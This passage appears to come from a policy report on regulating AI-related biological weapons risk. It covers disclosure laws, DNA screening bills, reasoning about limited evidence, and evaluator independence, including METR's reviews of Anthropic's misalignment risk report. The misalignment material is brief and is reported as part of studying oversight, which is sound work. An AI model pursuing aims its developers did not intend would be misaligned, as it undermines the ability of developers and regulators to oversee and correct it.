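| Executive Order 14409 | May give the government up to 30 days' access to covered models | The order, but not the benchmark or framework | Nobody, because the review is voluntary |
| White House accord | Promise internal controls and independent audits | The accord | Nobody, because the promises are voluntary |
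| EU AI Act | Must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Sometimes a summary; the European Commission can demand much more | The Commission, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Must publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report critical incidents to the state | The framework and summaries, with some redactions | The state attorney general, through the courts |

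The European system is only partly public. Companies that follow the code send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The legal duties themselves are public, which is the important difference from the American review. A company can read what it must do, challenge a fine in the EU's courts, and ask the Commission to reconsider a decision that a model poses systemic risk.

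California's rules for sensitive information would suit biology. Developers can remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing, unlike when CAISI finishes a test and publishes nothing.

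Under both laws, developers still do most of the assessment, so the conflicts of interest remain and their conclusions can still be wrong. The summaries under California's law can also be as vague as the thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised. European and Californian regulators lack the American government's secret knowledge of weapons programmes. They may be able to tell that a company has skipped a test, but find it much harder to tell that it has tested for the wrong thing.

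### Bills on DNA synthesis screening

Rules on DNA suppliers deal with a later step, when someone tries to turn information into biological material. These companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and many screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. American suppliers have mostly done this voluntarily.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework encouraged screening by telling institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for a screening requirement tied to federal funding. Such a requirement would not cover private buyers without federal money, who could still look for a supplier that does not screen.

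Congress could close that gap by regulating the suppliers themselves. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 would have required them to screen, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department make screening mandatory. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

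Legislators can debate these bills without relying much on classified tests of AI models. Screening would be useful whether someone learned from a textbook or a chatbot, and outside researchers can study how well it works. It would not catch everything, and AI tools may make some dangerous sequences harder to recognise, so the rules would need regular updates.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

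Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publication could help attackers or let developers train their models for the test. Companies may also refuse to hand over unreleased models unless the government protects their trade secrets, as the executive order promises to do. Speed is another reason, since federal agencies often take a year or more to make a rule with public comment, while Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released its successor in June.

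These arguments are much stronger for test questions and results than for the framework as a whole. A hostile state would learn little from how long a review lasts, how a company becomes a trusted partner or where a developer can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Some of the framework might still need redacting. If officials suddenly added a threshold for one type of virus, for example, readers could guess what had worried them. That could justify withholding a paragraph, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to withhold the whole framework.

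Courts can do little when they have no decision to review. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's supply chain label because it was a formal act, and a judge examined officials' reasons for it. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, which left much less to challenge in court. A company that refused such a request and suffered for it could still sue under other laws, but it would first have to show what officials had decided and why.

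Members of Congress have somewhat more power. Those on the intelligence committees, such as Warner, can receive classified briefings, but they cannot show the evidence to voters or independent experts. Other members have mostly written letters. In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*), and several senators asked for information about the framework. Congress could also legislate. The Center for American Progress wants any law that lets a president restrict a model to require public disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules.

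Smaller companies have the least information. Officials left most open-source developers out when they previewed the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition from the political left and right has asked for it to be published. The order lets any developer ask whether its model would be covered, but a small firm that disliked the answer could not repeat the test, check whether the NSA had set the model up properly, or see whether a larger competitor's model had been held to the same standard.

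## When is limited evidence enough to justify regulation?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI and biological weapons before anyone can establish how large the danger is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

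The dilemma is especially hard in biology. Researchers who directly tested whether AI helps people make a biological weapon might break national laws or weapons treaties, and governments classify much of what they know. Good studies are also slow. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws typically take years to pass, while models improve from month to month.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

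In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Steph Guerra of RAND (2026) calls for governments to build several layers of protection now, before AI's usefulness for weapons becomes undeniable or somebody demonstrates it. Guerra supports early action despite telling Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). A RAND report that Guerra led recommends nine measures to control access to risky information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse and deter attackers.

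The best argument for acting early is that some mistakes are permanent. Nobody can undo an outbreak or recall a model's files once people have downloaded them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. If a government waits for proof that such a tool is dangerous, people who might misuse it may already have a copy.

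Early choices can be hard to change later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the underlying design alone. The report also argues that evidence includes more than past harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

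The problem with this reasoning is that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough, including a restriction that delays a vaccine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. Guerra addresses the burden on science with tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists still use the data that is easiest to misuse. This would reduce the burden, though somebody would have to decide who counts as legitimate.

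### Waiting for stronger evidence

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risks", the danger it adds to that of older computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all of these statements and mostly disagrees with them.

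Marginal risk, which is the same idea as uplift, is worth asking about. If a novice can get the same help from a web search as from an AI model, restricting the models will burden biologists without stopping anyone.

A rule written too early may also address only part of the problem. Edward You represented the FBI when American officials drew up their 2010 guidance for companies that make DNA to order. The group had to work out what people were ordering and why. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that it knew more about the first question and developed lists of worrying sequences, but did much less about intent. He would now bring in people who understand logistics and how suppliers deal with their customers. The guidance's basic approach is still in use 16 years later.

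AI rules can go out of date quickly. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A threshold based on training doesn't count that additional computing power.

In biology, conclusive evidence might have to come from an attack. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Those flights were real evidence of safety, but they also made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. The absence of AI-assisted outbreaks so far offers similarly limited reassurance.

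People who ask for more evidence may also profit from the delay. Casper and colleagues describe how companies used such requests to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They also criticise a 2024 article, which called for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" AI policies, because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded technology start-ups. These interests don't make the argument for waiting wrong, and Casado can be right about marginal risk even if his firm has a financial interest in AI. But they are a reason to ask people who want to wait what evidence would change their minds.

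### Passing rules that produce evidence first

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which govern what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a labelling rule, which costs less and gives people information they lack.

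"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registering the most capable models with a government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

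Newsom asked for the California report in the month of his veto, and it reaches similar conclusions. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm. They argue that a company may already have the evidence a government is waiting for. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that cast doubt on the harm. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but it concludes that governments should require disclosure and have someone independent check it.

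Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, two of the five people whose undisclosed ties Casper and colleagues criticised, also worked on the California report. Their ties give them some reason to prefer disclosure to tougher rules. But AI companies do not obviously gain from outside checks, and Li and Liang's critics want much the same checks. Newsom signed SB 53, which includes duties to publish and report, about three months after the California report came out.

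Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, suggest treating disagreement among experts as a reason to gather evidence faster. This would suit biology, where a larger laboratory trial with current models could resolve much of the disagreement.

However, a reporting rule does not by itself stop anyone from making a weapon. A government could collect reports for years and never act on them, which is roughly what the tobacco companies hoped for when they called for more research. The reports would also come largely from developers, who have conflicts of interest, and some findings would be too sensitive to publish. Casper and colleagues respond well to the complaint that their measures would burden industry, since the largest developers have already promised to adopt many of these measures. They offer less to a government that receives alarming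 evidence and has not decided how to respond.

### Agreeing on triggers and responses in advance

Raj Panjabi's proposal is meant for that situation. In 2023, when he ran biosecurity at the White House, he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately.

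Panjabi said to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained person-to-person transmission would indicate a real emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise. Agreeing on the sign beforehand made it easier to wait, and would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

He wants governments to do the same for AI and biology, and proposes three triggers:

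| What would count as a trigger | What it should set off |
|---|---|
| Evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators try to misuse models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
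| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers |

Panjabi cares about signs that people are turning AI's advice into physical work. A chatbot that answers a dangerous question would not meet any of his criteria. He thinks Bill Gates was right to warn in September 2026 that AI had crossed dangerous thresholds that year, but says nothing followed because nobody had decided in advance how to respond.

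RAND researchers have developed a similar scheme for specialised biological AI tools. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) matches dangerous abilities with policy responses, including preparations to make before a tool has the ability. The researchers find that no existing mechanism ties protections to specific advances in the technology. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions another option, requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. This shifts the burden of proof to developers, so a lack of evidence would delay the model's release instead of the regulation.

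Triggers work less well when nobody can see whether they have been met. Bird flu patients go to emergency rooms, but someone working on a weapon will try to hide. Panjabi wants a DNA order from an AI model to trigger the use of tracing tools, but it would be hard to notice such an order without those tools. Independent testing is also one of the best ways to find out whether his first trigger has been met. At least some of his responses therefore need to be in place before the triggers are met, which brings his proposal close to the case for rules that produce evidence.

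Officials could also disagree about whether AI had "substantially" reduced the experience someone needs, just as developers can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" uplift. A numerical threshold would help, such as a specific difference in success rates in a trial of a specified size. Who decides also matters, as the NSA director's double role under Executive Order 14409 shows.

### A worked example

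A calculation with invented numbers can help show how much evidence a rule needs. Suppose an outbreak caused with AI's help would cost society 100, and a rule costing 2 would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the rule saves 5 on average. If the chance is 1 per cent, it saves only 0.5. The rule saves more than it costs when the chance is above 4 per cent, because half of 4 per cent of 100 is 2.

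Officials at first see a 1 per cent chance that an outbreak will happen unless something prevents it, so they leave the rule unchanged. Then an agency reports that this danger is real. To decide how much to believe the report, officials need to know how much more likely the agency would be to send it if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose the agency is five times as likely to send a warning when the danger is real as when it is not. In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 10. The agency would send a warning in five of those 10 (50 per cent) and a false warning in 99 of the other 990 (10 per cent). The danger would therefore be real in five of the 104 situations in which officials receive a warning, or 4.8 per cent, which is just enough to justify the rule.

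The same result comes from multiplying odds. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the report multiplies them by five to give 5 to 99. This method makes it easy to compare other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | Does the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1% | No |
| One report, five times likelier if the danger is real | 4.8% | Yes |
| One report, three times likelier if the danger is real | 2.9% | No |
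| Two independent reports, each three times likelier | 8.3% | Yes |
| Two reports, each three times likelier, that rest on the same source | 2.9% | No |

Two fairly weak reports can therefore justify more than a single strong one can, but only if they are independent. When two agencies repeat what one informant told them, the second report adds nothing. American analysts made the mistake of treating such reports as independent when they assessed Iraq's supposed mobile weapons plants. Reports are often partly independent, for instance when two agencies share an informant but one also has satellite images. The chance would then lie between 2.9 and 8.3 per cent, and officials can only work out where if the agencies tell them what each report is based on.

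### How a conflict of interest changes the result

Suppose the warning comes instead from a company that would benefit from alarm, perhaps because it hopes for rules that its smaller rivals will struggle to meet. The company warns in six of the 10 situations where the danger is real, one more than the agency, but also in 198 of the other 990, twice as many as the agency. Its warning is only three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. It therefore raises the chance that the danger is real to 2.9 per cent instead of 4.8, which is too low to justify the rule.

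The company may have interpreted ambiguous results in the way that suited it, without lying. Its warning is still some evidence, so officials would be wrong to ignore it completely.

A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the source's interest. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. Its developer is about to launch it and so has reason to keep quiet, but would give a warning in 20 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 2 per cent where it is not. A warning is then 10 times as likely if the danger is real, and would raise the chance of danger from 1 to about 9 per cent. If the developer says nothing is wrong, the chance falls only to about 0.8 per cent, because the developer would usually say that even if the danger were real. Similarly, if a government never publishes its findings on American models, its silence shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

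Real developers' incentives are harder to identify, because developers can gain from either reassuring people or alarming them. Officials would have to judge which incentive was stronger when the company made its statement.

Regulators need to know what a source has left out. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people send to US regulators, distinguishes "issue advocates", who offer evidence that narrows the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who offer evidence that widens it. Everything an advocate submits may be true, but if they ran ten studies and submitted only the three most alarming, those three are weaker evidence than they seem.

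### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 per cent, and nobody knows what that figure should be. If officials had started at 0.1 per cent, even the two independent reports would have raised the chance to only 0.9 per cent. If they had started at 2 per cent, one of the weaker reports would have been enough. Even the middle half of the forecasters surveyed about the Active Site trial gave estimates of the chance of a major outbreak that differed by a factor of up to 200. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. There are past cases involving biological weapons, but hardly any in which AI assisted.

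The effect of the rule is just as uncertain. If it cut the chance of an outbreak by a tenth instead of a half, perhaps because attackers switched to open models, it would be worth adopting only at a probability above 20 per cent. If the outbreak would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the original rule would be justified at any probability above 0.4 per cent, and officials should have adopted it before any report arrived. Much of the disagreement between people who would act early and people who would wait is about how well the rule would work and how much an outbreak would cost, and better intelligence on hostile groups would do little to settle it.

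A single total also doesn't show who bears the cost. The cost of 2 might fall mostly on university biologists and small companies, while everyone shares the benefit. It may include the loss of treatments that researchers would have found without the rule, and nobody can identify the patients who went without them. People may also reasonably want to pay more to avoid a catastrophe than its average cost.

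Governments can often start with a smaller step and change course when they learn more. The calculation also leaves out this option because it treats regulation as a one-time decision.

### Why cheap and reversible rules need less evidence

The evidence needed to justify a rule depends on the rule's cost. If the rule in the example cost 0.2 instead of 2 and worked equally well, it would be worth adopting whenever the chance of an outbreak was above 0.4 per cent, and officials would not need a report. A cheap rule will usually reduce the risk less than an expensive one. But if a duty to report attempted misuse cost 0.2 and cut the chance of an outbreak by only a tenth, it would still be worth adopting when that chance was above 2 per cent, so one of the weaker reports would be enough.

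Officials also need less evidence for a measure they can undo, because they can limit the damage if they are wrong. A developer can still publish a model's files after a three-month delay, but it can't take them back once they are published. This is a strong reason to allow short delays on modest evidence, but a weaker reason to allow long ones, because researchers can't recover the time they lose.

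Temporary measures can also last much longer than people expect. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, while it worked out how to review such experiments. The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017.

An expiry date can stop a temporary rule from becoming permanent through neglect. Suppose the rule in the example costs 1 a year for two years, the outbreak is equally likely to come in either year, and officials learn for certain after the first year whether the danger is real. If the rule lapses when the danger is not real, it will usually cost 1 instead of 2. The rule is then worth adopting if the probability that the danger is real is above about 2 per cent, instead of 4 per cent.

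An expiring rule is not always better than waiting. If officials would learn the same thing without the rule and could introduce it overnight, they would do better to wait out the year whenever the chance is below 4 per cent. At those lower probabilities, the expiring rule is better only if it produces the evidence itself or if a new law would pass too late to help. Both are plausible for AI and biology. For example, a rule requiring developers to share results with independent testers would produce evidence that might not otherwise exist.

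A useful rule with an expiry date can lapse when legislators are deadlocked or busy. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a 10-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Companies may also put off complying with a rule they expect to expire.

A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. For AI, they may need to change what the rule measures as well as the numbers in it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend being ready to replace a measure altogether, which would help with thresholds based on training.

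The choice between an expiry date and a review clause depends on what should happen to a rule if nobody acts. An expiry date suits a burdensome restriction based on limited evidence, such as a ban on some kinds of biological research with AI, because its supporters would have to make their case again to keep it. A review clause suits a light duty such as reporting attempted misuse, since keeping it a few years too long would do little harm and losing it by accident could leave officials without the evidence they need.

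## Which arrangements would reduce the conflicts of interest?

Several proposals would change who chooses evaluators, who pays them, what they can see or what they may publish. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of any of them on AI companies. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid, and far fewer of them filed false reports.

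### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

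The old system already had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so the researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements. Plants could also shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more business.

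The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and changed four things for the other 233. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

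Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put readings below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below it, where they looked plausible. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from choosing more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also responded by polluting less, especially the dirtiest ones.

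Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The effect would probably be smaller in AI. Some of Gujarat's auditors probably invented numbers, and there is no public evidence that AI evaluators do that. The engineering colleges could also check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can check a judgment about "meaningful uplift" so directly, because developers rarely define it with a number.

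A second team can repeat parts of a biosecurity evaluation at low cost, for example by rerunning a random fifth of a question set or by marking a sample of a model's answers without seeing the first team's marks. Laboratory trials cost too much to repeat routinely, but other researchers can re-examine the records, as RAND and SecureBio did with the notebooks from the Active Site trial.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

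Gujarat's auditors at least worked for firms separate from the ones they audited. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while the company paid them and managed their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials assessing the plane did not learn of the change. A faulty sensor set off the software before each of two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

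The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that, in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020, partly by giving the FAA more control over which employees could do this work. The FAA's acting head had told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

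The Boeing case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because it is a single case and manufacturers' employees had helped certify airliners for decades while flying became much safer. But it shows that even when the law requires testing, the company can still end up doing much of the work. If Congress made testing compulsory without giving CAISI a much larger budget, CAISI would have a more severe staffing problem than the FAA's.

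### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme would require developers to pay into a common fund. An independent body would choose an evaluator for each model and pay it a fixed fee whatever the result. This would reduce evaluators' incentive to please developers in the hope of winning more work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

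The cost would be small for the largest companies. If six developers each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million, three times CAISI's budget. That could pay for about 15 laboratory trials at $1.9 million each, the cost of Active Site's trial, although much of the money would go to cheaper tests.

The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test an advanced model for biological risk. Assigning one of three or four evaluators at random would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same companies again.

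Assigning evaluators to developers at random could also make the tests worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that testers who already knew their safeguards discovered more than newcomers did. A fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the developer could not dismiss the evaluator, would keep some of the benefit of familiarity. Developers would also have to give the assigned evaluator proper access.

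### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting federally funded research and development centres between developers and the agencies that judge their models. The government pays these centres for long-term research, but universities and other outside organisations run them. The Federation suggests that the Defense Department choose from centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and one run by MITRE, a nonprofit.

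The centre would examine the tests and results and leave the final decision to the agencies. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme for checking cloud services before federal agencies use them. In FedRAMP, though, the cloud company usually hires and pays its assessor. Contracts for such centres restrict outside work, so the centre would not depend on AI developers for money.

Having a second team with clearance review the tests would mainly help with the NSA director's double role under the executive order. The team could catch a badly designed test without making it public. The review would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

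The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. If the Pentagon were in court with a developer, as it has been with Anthropic, a centre that relied on Pentagon money might hesitate to report that the company's model was safe. The Federation also designed its proposal for the executive order's computer security tests, and it cites the centres' experience in AI and cybersecurity.

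For biology, the government could use the Energy Department's national laboratories, which are also federally funded research centres but have a different sponsor and more relevant staff. One of them, Los Alamos, has already run a small laboratory study of uplift. Spreading the work across departments would make it harder for any one department to influence every result, though they would all still answer to the same president.

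### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of AI companies, with four levels that indicate how much confidence readers can place in the findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions apply mainly to one system. Higher-level audits cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety.

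They recommend level one, which matches the best current practice, for all the most capable models. The leading developers should soon reach level two, where auditors see more private information and depend less on the company's statements. Auditors at level four could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels three and four are not yet feasible.

A biosecurity auditor at level two might read the company's unpublished uplift trials, interview the scientists who judged the results and check whether staff act on the filters' warnings. The company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than just confirm the company's. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, so a favourable report on a filter would lapse if the company changed the filter.

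The proposal includes several rules on independence:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor.
- People moving between a company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait for a set period.

Governments could apply the waiting period to their own testers too, but a long one would make it harder to recruit people who understand the models.

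Grading audits by level of access would help readers tell a week of questions typed into a chatbot from months of work inside a company. But a high level of access would not make an auditor independent if the company still chose and paid it. Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors when it reformed financial auditing in 2002, after Enron's collapse. It created a body to inspect and fine auditors, but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the financial regulator had recommended it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

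Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that governments require audits of the models they buy, especially for health and defence. That could create demand for audits before any general law passed, but it would also add costs that would be harder for small developers to bear.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

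METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026, which did not deal with biology, show what an outside reviewer can conclude when the public cannot see all the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, which contained material left out of the public version.

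The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. Limited ability will stop being reassuring as models improve. The reviewers also considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR disclosed all this, which makes the review more credible than one with unknown terms. But a company that can veto a review may still influence how the reviewers write it.

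The terms had changed by November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

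METR also used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed.

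A reviewer could do much the same for biology without publishing anything dangerous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply Dario Amodei wrote in October, which said that Anthropic had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". A reviewer with access to those trials could report how many people took part, whether there was a fair comparison group, and whether the results justified the concern.

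Anthropic has started to give some outsiders much deeper access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has the biology expertise such a review would need, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

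*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026, roughly "Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis").

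Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with such close ties to a client might have to step aside.

Gyges is right that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent. Amodei's comparison with government supervisors inside banks is therefore a poor one, because a bank cannot tell its regulator to leave. But METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that its staff's social ties have not stopped it from criticising the company.

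Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, because outsiders can't tell from a verdict alone whether the evaluators did a good job. If evaluators had to show their work, companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, was writing about the danger of losing control of AI. In biology, evaluators would have to withhold more, but they could usually publish sample sizes, margins of error and how they chose their comparison group.

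### Legal protection for independent testers

A "safe harbour" would protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they test public models in good faith and follow agreed rules. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers.

Protecting outside testers would reduce developers' control over who examines their models and what those testers publish. It would cost the public very little. Developers could start immediately by changing their terms of use, but legislators would need to protect testers from companies that refused.

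Computer security offers a partial precedent for protecting AI testers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, so AI testers would need broader protection.

Rules that protect testers are harder to write for biology, because someone looking for help with a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, and avoid leaving a gap in legal liability. A scheme for biology could require testers to register beforehand, report weaknesses privately and leave dangerous details out of their publications. Registration would keep out some capable independent researchers, and whoever ran the register could favour friendly ones.

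A safe harbour would also leave large gaps, because it would not give testers access to an unreleased model, a version with reduced safeguards or the company's own trial results. Employees can see all of these, so whistleblower protection is a useful addition. However, it works only when an employee recognises a problem and is willing to risk their career.

### Testing required by statute

A law could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release. Government testers would then no longer need a company's goodwill to see its next model. If the law also set a minimum testing period and required access to versions with and without safeguards, developers could not comply by handing over a heavily safeguarded model for a few days.

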